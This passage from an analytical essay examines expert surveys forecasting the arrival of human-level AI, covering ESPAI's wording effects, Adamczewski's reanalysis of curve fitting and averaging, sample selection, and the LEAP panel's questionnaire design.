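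Grace and colleagues treat this as an extreme case, and suggest that expertise and training in mathematics might protect their respondents from the effect. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant argued similarly that most of the tournament's experts already had views on the subject. Another agreed but objected that this doesn't show how much smaller the effect would be. An effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink considerably and still be very large.

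ESPAI also tested the wording of its extinction question and found much smaller differences. In 2023 one group gave the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5%. A second group was asked about the next hundred years only, and its median was also 5%. A third was asked about extinction through human inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. The third median should logically be no higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts had found the same reversal in 2022 with about 150 people in each group and thought it might be noise. That explanation is less plausible now that the reversal has recurred with groups of 1,321 and 661. The medians differ by at most a factor of two, but all three versions asked for a percentage without giving example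 odds, so the experiment can't show how example odds would affect AI researchers' answers.

The lesson for forecast dates is limited. Example odds matter most when people estimate very small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is nearly impossible may type 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. An even chance of HLMI is far above that range. The chance of FAOL within twenty years falls within it, and the 2016 medians for that question differed from those for HLMI by a factor of a thousand. AI researchers' answers can evidently vary by orders of magnitude when the probabilities are small enough, although that difference came from asking a different question, not from giving examples.

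### Levels and changes

The headline date moved by 13 years, which is less than either wording effect. In 2023 the headline would have been 2040 or 2057 if the team had used only one question format, and 2116 if it had used the occupations question for its headline. The 2047 date is therefore not reliable to within 13 years.

Even if the question's wording biased the forecasts, the change between 2022 and 2023 could still be real, because a bias that is the same in both years does not affect the difference between them. The 2023 survey reused the HLMI question from the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) and kept the same mixture of formats.

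Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 horizons, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 horizon of 37 years. This comparison is deliberately harsh, and the margin is thin, since the two horizons end in 2057 and 2059. It is fairer to compare answers to the same question format, and in both formats the horizon fell by twelve years between 2022 and 2023.

How big the change was depends on how wording acts on an answer. If it adds a fixed number of years, the two formats agree perfectly. If it multiplies the horizon, they disagree, because twelve years is 26% of 46 and 41% of 29. Tasks and occupations give the opposite picture. Their horizons fell by very different numbers of years, 14 and 49, but both by a little over a third. All four comparisons show a fall of somewhere between a quarter and two fifths. (The 2022 figures for the separate formats predate the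 team's recleaning of the data, so small differences mean little.)

Even when the wording stays the same, comparisons between surveys can mislead if the effect of that wording changes over time, and there are signs that it can. From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI horizon shortened while the FAOL horizon lengthened by twenty years, although the FAOL samples were small. In the 2019 follow-up, 49 people who had answered the original HLMI question in 2016 answered it again in the same format. Among the 22 asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and a test across their answers found a shift towards later dates (p = 0.03). Among the 27 asked for years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, and the test found no significant shift (p = 0.86). With so few people the difference could be chance, but the two formats would have led to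 different conclusions about whether opinions had changed.

Respondents may also have interpreted the same wording differently in the two surveys. A researcher who read "unaided machines" in June 2022 may have pictured a robot in a kitchen, while the same researcher in October 2023 may have pictured ChatGPT and thought mostly of text tasks. Such a shift in interpretation could explain part of the 13-year fall. The similar proportional fall for FAOL is evidence against this, because those respondents had considered truck driving, surgery and shop work just before they gave their date.

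## Reanalysing the same answers

To get a survey date such as 2047, analysts clean the answers, fit a curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Each step involves choices, so two careful analysts could publish different dates from the same answers. In December 2024 Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and put the 50% date for automating all tasks or occupations at 2073, about 25 years after the published date for HLMI. The dates differ mostly because he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers. His other choices barely changed the 50% date, although one of them greatly changed the ends of the forecast.

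### Cleaning the answers

In 2023 Grace and colleagues had 17,793 sets of three answers about tasks, occupations, HLMI and FAOL. They removed just under 8% of the sets, against about 4% in 2022. The two largest groups removed were 568 incomplete sets and 555 sets in which the probability fell as the years went on. They also removed 117 sets whose probabilities added up to 100% and came from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere, a pattern that suggests the misreading described earlier. Another 116 sets had no usable number.

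The analysts corrected other answers. They changed "2033" to 10 where the question asked for a number of years, and "<20" to 20. They also found that the exact figure used for "never", 100,000,000 years, made no difference, because they average probabilities rather than years. The curve for someone who expects HLMI that late is flat at zero throughout the next few centuries, whether the figure is ten million or a hundred million years.

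Cleaning probably matters least of the four steps, since the recleaning of the 2022 answers moved their date by only one year.

### Fitting a curve to each person

The gamma distribution gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) · ∫ x^(k−1) · e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here k is the shape, θ is the stretch, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 1. With k = 1 this is the exponential curve, in which the event has the same chance of arriving every year if it has not arrived already. With k = 2 it becomes 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ), the formula used earlier for the imaginary researcher. A computer searches for the k and θ that give the smallest value of

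(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where each p is a probability the respondent gave and each t is the matching number of years.

The formula supplies probabilities that the respondent never gave. For example, the curve through the 2016 medians of 1%, 10% and 30% reaches 90% after roughly 130 years. Someone who gave those answers might think HLMI is more likely than not to prove impossible, but a gamma curve can't represent that opinion because it always approaches 100% eventually. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why their combined curve rose more steeply than one drawn by LOESS, a smoothing method that fits a line to everyone's points without assuming a formula.

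Adamczewski instead objected that many of the curves miss the points they are supposed to pass through. When the three points don't fit a gamma curve, the procedure tends to match two of them and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

The cause is the squared error. Fitting 99.98% where someone said 90% costs about 0.01, the same as fitting 60% where someone said 50%, although the first mistake changes the forecast far more. Adamczewski therefore tried log loss, which for each point is

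−[p · log F(t) + (1 − p) · log(1 − F(t))]

This penalty grows very large when the curve gives a probability near 0% or 100% and the respondent did not. He also tried other standard families of curves, and then "flexible" curves of his own that pass through all three points exactly. The mathematics behind the flexible curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.

Log loss hardly changed the combined forecast, and the flexible curves changed it only slightly more. He suggests that this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he does not fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect. So the gamma curve poorly represents what some respondents believe, perhaps one in seven, but it is not the reason for the survey's forecast of 2047.

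### Averaging the curves

Imagine a survey with two respondents. One gives HLMI a 50% chance within 10 years, the other within 100. For simplicity, let both have exponential curves, so that a person whose median is m years gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/m) by year t. The average of the two curves reaches 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1

which happens at about 26 years. By then the early respondent's curve stands at 83.5% and the late respondent's at 16.5%. Neither of them gave a date near 26 years, and it is well short of 55, the midpoint of their two answers.

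| Early respondent's median | Late respondent's median | Average curve reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 years | 26 years |
| 5 years | 100 years | 16 years |
| 10 years | 50 years | 20 years |

Early answers affect the group's date more than late ones. Halving the early respondent's horizon shortens it by five years and brings the group's date ten years closer, while halving the late respondent's horizon shortens it by fifty years and brings the group's date only six years closer. At the 26-year mark, both changes raise the average by about seven percentage points. But once the early respondent is almost certain, the average curve is nearly flat around that point, so the same rise makes it cross 50% much earlier.

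In the real data, too, the averaged curve gives earlier dates than the median answers. Among people whom the 2023 survey asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the averaged curve reaches 50% at 17. Among those asked for probabilities, the median answer for 40 years was 50%, while the averaged curve reaches 50% at 34 years.

Averaging also produces a forecast that is less certain about timing than the individual forecasts behind it. The two-person average rises from 25% at about 8 years to 75% at about 100, while the early respondent's own curve rises by the same amount between years 4 and 20. The early part of the group curve comes mostly from the optimists and the later part mostly from the sceptics. This is how the 2023 forecast for HLMI can reach 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047 but 80% only in 2110.

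Most of the alternatives fail on this kind of data. The most obvious is to average the years. In their earlier poll, Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and found a median of 2040 for a 50% chance but a mean of 2081. They pointed out that nobody can answer earlier than the present, while late answers have almost no limit. The problem is much worse in ESPAI's data because of the "never" answers. In 2023, the mean wait was 1,310 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and about 457,000 years for a 90% chance, while the medians were 20 and 50 years.

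Some forecasters prefer to average forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking a root. This gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether someone who answers 0.1% has really thought about how it differs from 1%. The method is impractical for ESPAI because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole group's answer zero.

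Adamczewski avoided this problem by capping the extreme answers. He found that the ordinary average behaves roughly like a geometric mean that counts every probability below 10% as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%. He thinks that is too much capping, because the survey itself asked people when they expected the probability to reach 10% and 90%.

The remaining option is the median, which takes the middle of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. Taking the middle date for each probability gives the same result, and this is the only reason he gives for choosing the median. The median doesn't depend on how far the minority's answers are from the rest. If a third respondent, also with a median of 100 years, is added to the imaginary survey, the average curve reaches 50% after about 46 years and the median curve after 100. The median curve would still take 100 years if the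 early respondent expected HLMI next week.

Zhang and colleagues instead drew a single gamma curve from the median of respondents' k values and the median of their θ values. They cited evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. Applied to the 2016 answers, it puts the 50% date at 2058, three years earlier than the usual estimate of 2061.

### What the reanalysis changed

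| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The bottom row is Adamczewski's preferred analysis, and the other two are his calculations using the original method. His FAOL date is 2110, while the published date is 2116. He would rather people did not quote the 50% year at all. He suggests saying instead that the median expert gives automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

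The bottom row differs from the HLMI row in its curve family, its pooling of the HLMI and FAOL answers, and its use of the median. The curve family hardly matters, and the effects of the other two can be roughly separated. Averaging the HLMI and FAOL curves with equal weight, and interpolating between the published points, gives a 50% date of around 2070. That is within a few years of 2073, so pooling accounts for nearly all the change in the 50% date. The same rough average reaches 20% in the mid-2030s and 80% some time after 2150. Using the median instead moves the 20% date about a dozen years later and the 80% date at least half a century earlier.

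A median curve is likely to look more confident than an average one, and Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. It is strongest for FAOL, where the answers for the years around 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The median leaves out the doubters once they become a minority, but they still lower the average. Even for the year 2500, when most respondents' curves are close to certainty, enough people remain doubtful to keep the average well below 100%, which is where the strange date of 2843 comes from.

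Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and he calls the original averaging a reasonable option. His headline range, 2048 to 2103, spans only 55 years because he used the median, the choice he trusts least. With averaging, the same pooled answers would give a range of well over a century.

He is much more confident about showing disagreement among respondents. The survey's published charts show a band for sampling error and a few dozen individual curves picked at random. He replaced these with a shaded area containing the middle half of all the curves. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and a quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. He chose the middle half because wider bands become uninformative, and one containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole chart.

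These figures are the most useful part of the reanalysis, because "20% by 2048" could be misread as a view most of the field roughly shares. The 20% is the middle of a range so wide that people at its two ends would presumably make quite different plans. Some of the width comes from the questions, since the pooled answers include both formats and both definitions, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. But people also disagree widely within a single question. On the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the respondent at the 15th percentile gave 4% and the one at the 85th gave 75%.

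### One question or two

Adamczewski argues for pooling the answers because HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event, so the answers to both are evidence about one date. The original team already averages over the two answer formats, and he sees no reason not to average over HLMI and FAOL as well. He also argues that readers will remember only one number, and will choose one themselves if the paper gives two. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

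Seven articles are a small sample, but the tilt towards 2047 is plausible, since that date is more striking than 2116 and Grace and colleagues describe HLMI first. Their abstract does give both dates.

There are still good reasons to keep the two sets of answers separate. Averaging them helps if both are noisy estimates of the same quantity. But if the order of the questions made one set better, the average may be worse than that set, and nobody knows which set it is. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume no disruption to science, so a pooled date also combines forecasts made under different assumptions.

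The weights are arbitrary too. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal influence. Without the resampling, the pooled date would have been earlier. If every question about the same event belongs in the pool, the extrapolation from progress in respondents' own subfields belongs there too. It gives a median of 19 years to human-level performance, close to the 24 for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL, so adding it would make the pooled date even earlier.

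The pooled figure of 2073 seems fair if a single number is needed, but it is a poor replacement for the two separate ones. The gap of about 70 years between them is evidence of how firmly researchers hold these views, and it is lost when the figures are pooled. Adamczewski is only moderately confident in the choice to pool them.

The reanalysis reached many readers through a post by Grilo (2025), *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, which reproduced its main passages and offered a bet to people who expect advanced AI much sooner than the median expert does. The title is fair to readers who had seen only the 2047 date. But the reanalysis uses the same researchers' answers that produced 2047, and its combined date is later because it includes FAOL answers that the survey team had published eleven months earlier. Its 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the HLMI forecast's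 2110.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* credits the work with several improvements and recommends the new code, which anyone can run. The older analysis relied on notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts plans to use his code for future surveys. Yet the journal version of the 2023 paper, published in October 2025, still fits gamma curves, averages them, and reports HLMI and FAOL separately.

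Averaging the respondents' probabilities is defensible. The average is easy to interpret, since it is the probability one would hold after picking a respondent at random and believing them. It also gives weight to minority views. If one researcher in ten answers "never", the others' probabilities have to average about 56% for the group to reach 50%, which seems a reasonable influence for a tenth of the sample. Most importantly, Grace and colleagues analysed the 2016 answers this way, and changing the method now would mean reworking every earlier survey before anyone could compare them.

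### Whether the 2023 shift survives

Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 answers, so he gives no new date for 2022. His work therefore can't show directly whether the 13-year shift depends on the method, though there is other relevant evidence.

Curve-fitting did not create the shift. Yuen's test, which found HLMI 12.5 years closer in 2023, used the years people typed in, without fitting curves. It averaged those years after trimming the extremes, so early answers got no extra weight. A few researchers who had recently come to expect HLMI very soon could move the averaged curve several years earlier on their own, as the two-person example shows, but the test would have discarded their answers, so the shift must have been fairly broad. The test left out the people asked for probabilities. The evidence for them is that their averaged curve moved twelve years earlier, and early answers do weigh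 more in that curve.

Pooling the HLMI and FAOL forecasts would not remove the shift either, because both moved earlier. Interpolation between the published 10% and 50% dates puts the 50% point of an equal-weight average in the 2090s for the 2022 survey and around 2070 for the 2023 survey. That is a shift of more than twenty years, compared with thirteen for HLMI alone. The larger figure is less reliable, because half of the 2022 average comes from that year's small FAOL sample, which may have been unusually sceptical.

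The median is the only choice that remains untested, but individual respondents' dates limit where it could fall in the 2023 survey. A median curve reaches 50% when half the respondents have reached 50%, which happens at about 20 years for the people asked for years and about 40 years for those asked for probabilities. The median date for HLMI alone, taken over both groups, must therefore lie between 2043 and 2063. Neither Adamczewski nor the survey team has published the matching figure for 2022, although the answers from that survey are public and his code would produce it. The trimmed comparison makes it likely that the median also moved earlier, but it could easily have moved by more or less than thirteen years.

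## New respondents or changed minds

Each wave of ESPAI drew a new sample of researchers, so the headline date alone can't show why the forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have changed their minds about HLMI, or the 2023 survey may have reached more people who already expected it early. The survey team gathered some evidence on who answered, and two other projects have surveyed the same people more than once.

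### Splitting the change in two

The change is easiest to divide between new respondents and changed minds in terms of probabilities, because the team averages probabilities, not dates. The 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. A gamma curve through the two published points of the 2022 forecast gives roughly 35% for the same year, so the difference to explain is about 15 percentage points.

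Suppose the respondents fall into groups, such as people who went to university in Asia and people who studied elsewhere. Let w be a group's share of the respondents and m its average probability for 2047. The overall average M then changed by

M₂₃ − M₂₂ = Σ w₂₂ · (m₂₃ − m₂₂) + Σ (w₂₃ − w₂₂) · m₂₃

where each sum runs over the groups. The left-hand sum is the change the survey would have found if the mix of respondents had stayed as it was in 2022, so it measures changed minds. The right-hand sum is what the new mix added.

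Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the 2022 respondents had studied in Asia and gave HLMI a 42% chance by 2047, while the other 70% gave it 32%. The average is 35%. In 2023, 40% had studied in Asia, and the two groups gave 56% and 46%, for an average of 50%. Both groups raised their probability by 14 points, so changed minds account for 14 of the 15 points. The remaining point comes from the change in who responded, because the share who had studied in Asia grew by 10 percentage points and that group's forecast was 10 points higher (0.1 × 10 = 1).

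The formula adjusts only for groups that someone has defined. If the 2023 survey had reached Asian-educated researchers who were more enthusiastic about AI than those in the 2022 survey, the formula would wrongly count the difference as changed minds. The split also depends somewhat on whether the effect of the new mix is calculated from the groups' 2023 opinions, as above, or their 2022 opinions.

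If one group's curve reaches 50% in 2040 and the other's in 2051, both are below 50% before 2040 and above it after 2051. Any mixture of the two therefore reaches 50% between those years, so changing the mix of respondents can move the combined date by at most 11 years.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if the sample had gone from having no Asian-educated respondents to having only them, the forecast date would have moved by about 11 years, two fewer than the observed 13. The real change in the mix must have been far smaller.

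This limit uses the 2023 gap, which was smaller than the gap in 2016. In the paper on the 2016 survey, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those educated in North America in 74. The 2019 follow-up found a difference in the same direction. Its coefficient for an Asian degree, −0.472 on the logarithm of years, means a horizon about 38% shorter than for a North American degree (the paper gives 49%, apparently through the same error as with its framing effect). If the 2022 gap was as large as the 2016 one, newcomers could in principle have produced the whole 13-year change, but only if the Asian-educated share had risen by about thirty percentage points in fourteen months. The gap would also have had to shrink from 44 years to 11 by 2023, which would have required many people to change their minds.

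### Who answered in 2023

The sample changed most obviously in 2023, when the list of venues grew from two to six. This brought in a wider range of specialties and more than tripled the number of invitations. Someone who works on planning or logic might well see the future of AI differently from someone who trains neural networks. But on the questions the team checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues compare authors from the four new venues with those from the original two and also find similar opinions.

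This is the best evidence against the idea that the wider list produced the earlier date, because it compares authors from the same venues. If the newcomers had caused the shift, the forecast from NeurIPS and ICML authors would have stayed near 2060.

It is unclear whether the people who replied in 2023 were the same sort of people as those who replied in 2022, because most of those invited never answered. The 2023 team found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, down from 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016. Low rates are normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%.

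The team tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they replied. It tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that many more people replied than in a similar group without one, and then offered the reward to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it linked to the earlier surveys. Those had already received a good deal of press coverage, so recipients could easily have found out what the questions were about.

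To see which groups were less likely to respond, the team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. This implies that roughly 9% of industry researchers and 10% of highly cited researchers responded, compared with 15% overall. The figures are approximate because the team made best guesses from web pages.

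A group's lower response rate distorts the forecast only if its members hold different views. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts, so the lower response rate among highly cited researchers is less of a worry. It is also less likely that the yearly turnover of conference authors, as new doctoral students arrive and others leave, changed the forecast. If a quarter of the people invited worked in industry, they would make up only about 15% of the respondents. Restoring them to a quarter would move the average by a tenth of the difference between their view and everyone else's, so a ten-year gap would change the headline forecast by roughly one year.

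Such a bias would also have to change between surveys to produce a shift. The absence of industry researchers from these samples seems to be long-standing. When Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents in 2019, they too found that respondents were more likely to work in academia and had published less influential work.

The remaining worry is a selection effect that would not show up in respondents' public profiles. ChatGPT may have made people who were excited about AI more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future. There is no direct measure of this, but we can work out how large the effect would have to be. If every researcher were either an optimist who gave HLMI an 85% chance by 2047 or a sceptic who gave it 15%, the average forecasts of 35% in 2022 and 50% in 2023 would mean that optimists rose from about 29% of respondents to half. For selective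 replying alone to cause this, optimists' likelihood of replying, relative to sceptics', would have had to grow 2.5-fold in fourteen months. That is much larger than any difference in response that the team measured.

Respondents also didn't seem to be mostly enthusiasts. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed, and 10.3% said the same about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Few people skipped questions once they had started the survey. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate was 90.3%, for the question about when AI researchers could be replaced.

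### The same people, three years later

Asking the same people twice is the clearest way to find out whether they changed their minds, and only one survey has done this with ESPAI's respondents. In late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed a new sample of conference authors and also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched to their earlier HLMI forecasts.

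The two groups got different questions, which matters for reading the results.

| | New sample | People recontacted from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the team wrote to | 2,652 authors at ICML and NeurIPS in 2018 | 352 respondents to the 2016 survey |
| Replies | 524 (20%) | 84 (24%) |
| HLMI forecasts used | 289 | 49 |
| The event | Machines together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
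| Told to assume that science continues undisrupted | No | Yes |
| Years shown in the fixed-years framing | 10, 20 and 50 | 10, 20 and 40 |
| 50% date | 2060 | 2076, up from 2062 in 2016 |

The new sample suggests, if anything, that researchers had become slightly more cautious by 2019. Its date of 2060 is two years later than the 2058 that the same method of averaging gives for all the 2016 respondents, even though the new sample was forecasting an easier event. Machines only had to do nine tasks in ten better than the median worker, and they didn't have to be cheaper. People whose views had not changed should have given an earlier date for that than the 2016 respondents gave for every task.

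The recontacted group provides similar evidence, and the definition it was given did not change. Its 50% date moved 14 years later in a little over three years. Three years passing without human-level AI would account for only about two of those 14 years.

With 49 people, though, the movement could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change when they ran randomisation tests, which shuffle the 2016 and 2019 labels many times to see how large a difference arises by accident. The shift was also confined to people who had typed probabilities, as the experiments on wording showed. 41 of the recontacted people also gave forecasts for narrower milestones, such as writing a best-seller, and these didn't differ significantly from their 2016 forecasts either.

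The returning respondents were not fully representative of the 2016 sample. Only 14% of them had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Since Asian-educated researchers tend to expect HLMI sooner, this may be why the returning group's 2016 forecast was 2062, while the whole sample's was 2058. It shouldn't create a change within the group, since each person's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones.

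This evidence covers only 2016 to 2019, when the cross-sectional results barely changed. Nobody has published a matched comparison of the same ESPAI respondents in 2022 and 2023, which would settle what happened in those fourteen months. The 2019 survey suggests that a stable average can hide large changes in individual forecasts. Returning respondents' forecasts may have moved by more than a decade while the figure for the whole field stayed within two years of its earlier value.

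### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It launched with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public, and the institute plans to survey them every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The experts were hand-picked, unlike ESPAI's conference authors, and many work on policy and do no machine learning.

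The first wave ran in the summer of 2025, and wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Wave 8 asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same report describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test.)

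The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but expect it slightly earlier, in 2047.

These years look similar to ESPAI's 2047 but are not directly comparable with it. LEAP's dates assume that the panel will agree on AGI this century. Without that assumption, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens in about 2057, on a straight line between the experts' 50% and 75% years. LEAP's AGI should also be easier to reach than HLMI, because it excludes physical work and lets the machine fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a person. So LEAP's experts seem more cautious than the researchers who answered the HLMI question in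 2023. Part of the reason may be that LEAP's definition refers to occupations, and ESPAI's forecasts were much later when the question used that word.

LEAP can't yet show whether anyone has changed their mind about the date of AGI. Its first repeated question was about the scale of AI's effects, and wave 8 was the first to include a question about the AGI date. The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered dangers, and the institute planned to cover benefits after that.

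The repeated question uses the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (the technology of a decade), electricity at level 8 (a century) and agriculture at level 9 (a millennium). Panelists assigned a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040. The institute could match the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both in the summer of 2025 and nine months later.

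| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average expected level | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters' average expected level | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public's average expected level | 7.18 | 7.25 |

At least among the experts and superforecasters, the same people answered both times, so the differences reflect changed minds. Most changed little. In the matched group, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The average rose because slightly more people made large increases than large decreases, and because many others moved up slightly. Surveying a new sample each time would have shown the small net rise but not the movement in both directions.

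The matched group can include at most about three quarters of the experts and superforecasters who joined at the launch. Those who had dropped out by the eighth wave may have had different views, and answering questions about AI every month may change how people think about it. The panelists also had a reason to revise upwards that was unrelated to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025 benchmark results had already exceeded most of their near-term forecasts.

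### A vote share reported as a probability

A panel is only useful if its members understand the questions the same way each time, and one of LEAP's first questions had trouble with this. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Besides the complaint that it offered only three choices, there was a problem with what its answers meant. The institute's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had not asked anyone for that probability.

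The questionnaire asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 15% of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 15% for that scenario. The original report would have presented this as a 15% chance of rapid progress.

To make things worse, a footnote in the report described a third quantity, the probability that panelists will choose a given scenario. titotal shows with an example how far this can be from a person's real belief. Take a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, trusts the panel to recognise it 90% of the time, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will call progress rapid when it isn't. For this person the chance of a "rapid" verdict is

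0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

which is more than half as large again as the 23% the panelist believes. When a forecaster thinks an outcome unlikely, allowing for mistakes by the judges usually pushes the number up.

titotal suspects that many panelists misread the question, since the people who wrote the report had mixed up the three quantities themselves. The question ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it scenario descriptions, and did not remind readers at the end what they were supposed to estimate. At least one superforecaster admitted to having answered the wrong question. If others did the same, the published 23% is an average of answers to different questions, and no correction to the text can undo that.

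The institute corrected the text in December 2025. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute's staff defended the question's design because they want to score forecasters. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a panel vote is easy to count. The staff also argued that the mistake has little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the problems with this question don't invalidate the other results, and that the panel needs some questions that can be scored. The suggested remedy is to ask for the plain probability first and add a separate question about how the panel will vote.

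I find the remedy convincing because a forecast of a vote mixes a belief about AI with one about the voters, and a single number can't separate them.

The AGI question in wave 8 has a milder form of the same problem. It did ask for a probability and a year, but for when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after AGI is developed.

### Lab researchers and academics

Some critics would say the surveys track the wrong people. Most conference authors work at universities, while the most important systems come from a few companies whose staff see new models months before anyone else. Industry researchers were also the least likely to reply in 2023, so ESPAI might mainly record the views of people outside those companies.

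Interviews from August and September 2025 give this objection some support. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously, and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether there was a clear path to AI systems that do AI research, a step that many people expect to bring HLMI much closer. Researchers at the companies mostly thought that steadily improving existing methods provided one. The academics were more divided, and several thought that new ideas were needed to overcome major obstacles, such as the difficulty of judging which research ideas are good.

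The interviewees disagreed about the reason for this divide. One person with experience of a leading company said that researchers there had watched models improve from the inside while one argument after another about the models' limits turned out to be wrong. If that is right, the company researchers have better evidence, and outsiders should move towards their view. Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which a person who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crank.

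The idea that believers move to the companies raises the same problem as the surveys, where a shift in forecasts could come from new respondents or changed minds. If it is right, company researchers expect more from AI partly because of who joined, and their optimism is weaker evidence of what they saw there. Nobody has followed researchers from before they joined a company until after, so the interviews can't show how much of the gap comes from who joined and how much from what they saw after joining.

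They also don't show how large the gap is in years, because Field and colleagues did not collect arrival dates. Field and colleagues also chose participants partly through personal recommendations and used an AI model to categorize some of the answers. The divide had exceptions, since one of the professors saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The one professor from China reported that people there mostly dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, which seems to conflict with ESPAI's finding that researchers educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner. Both could be true if those researchers expect capable machines early but not explosive self-improvement, or if the ones who moved abroad think differently from those who stayed.

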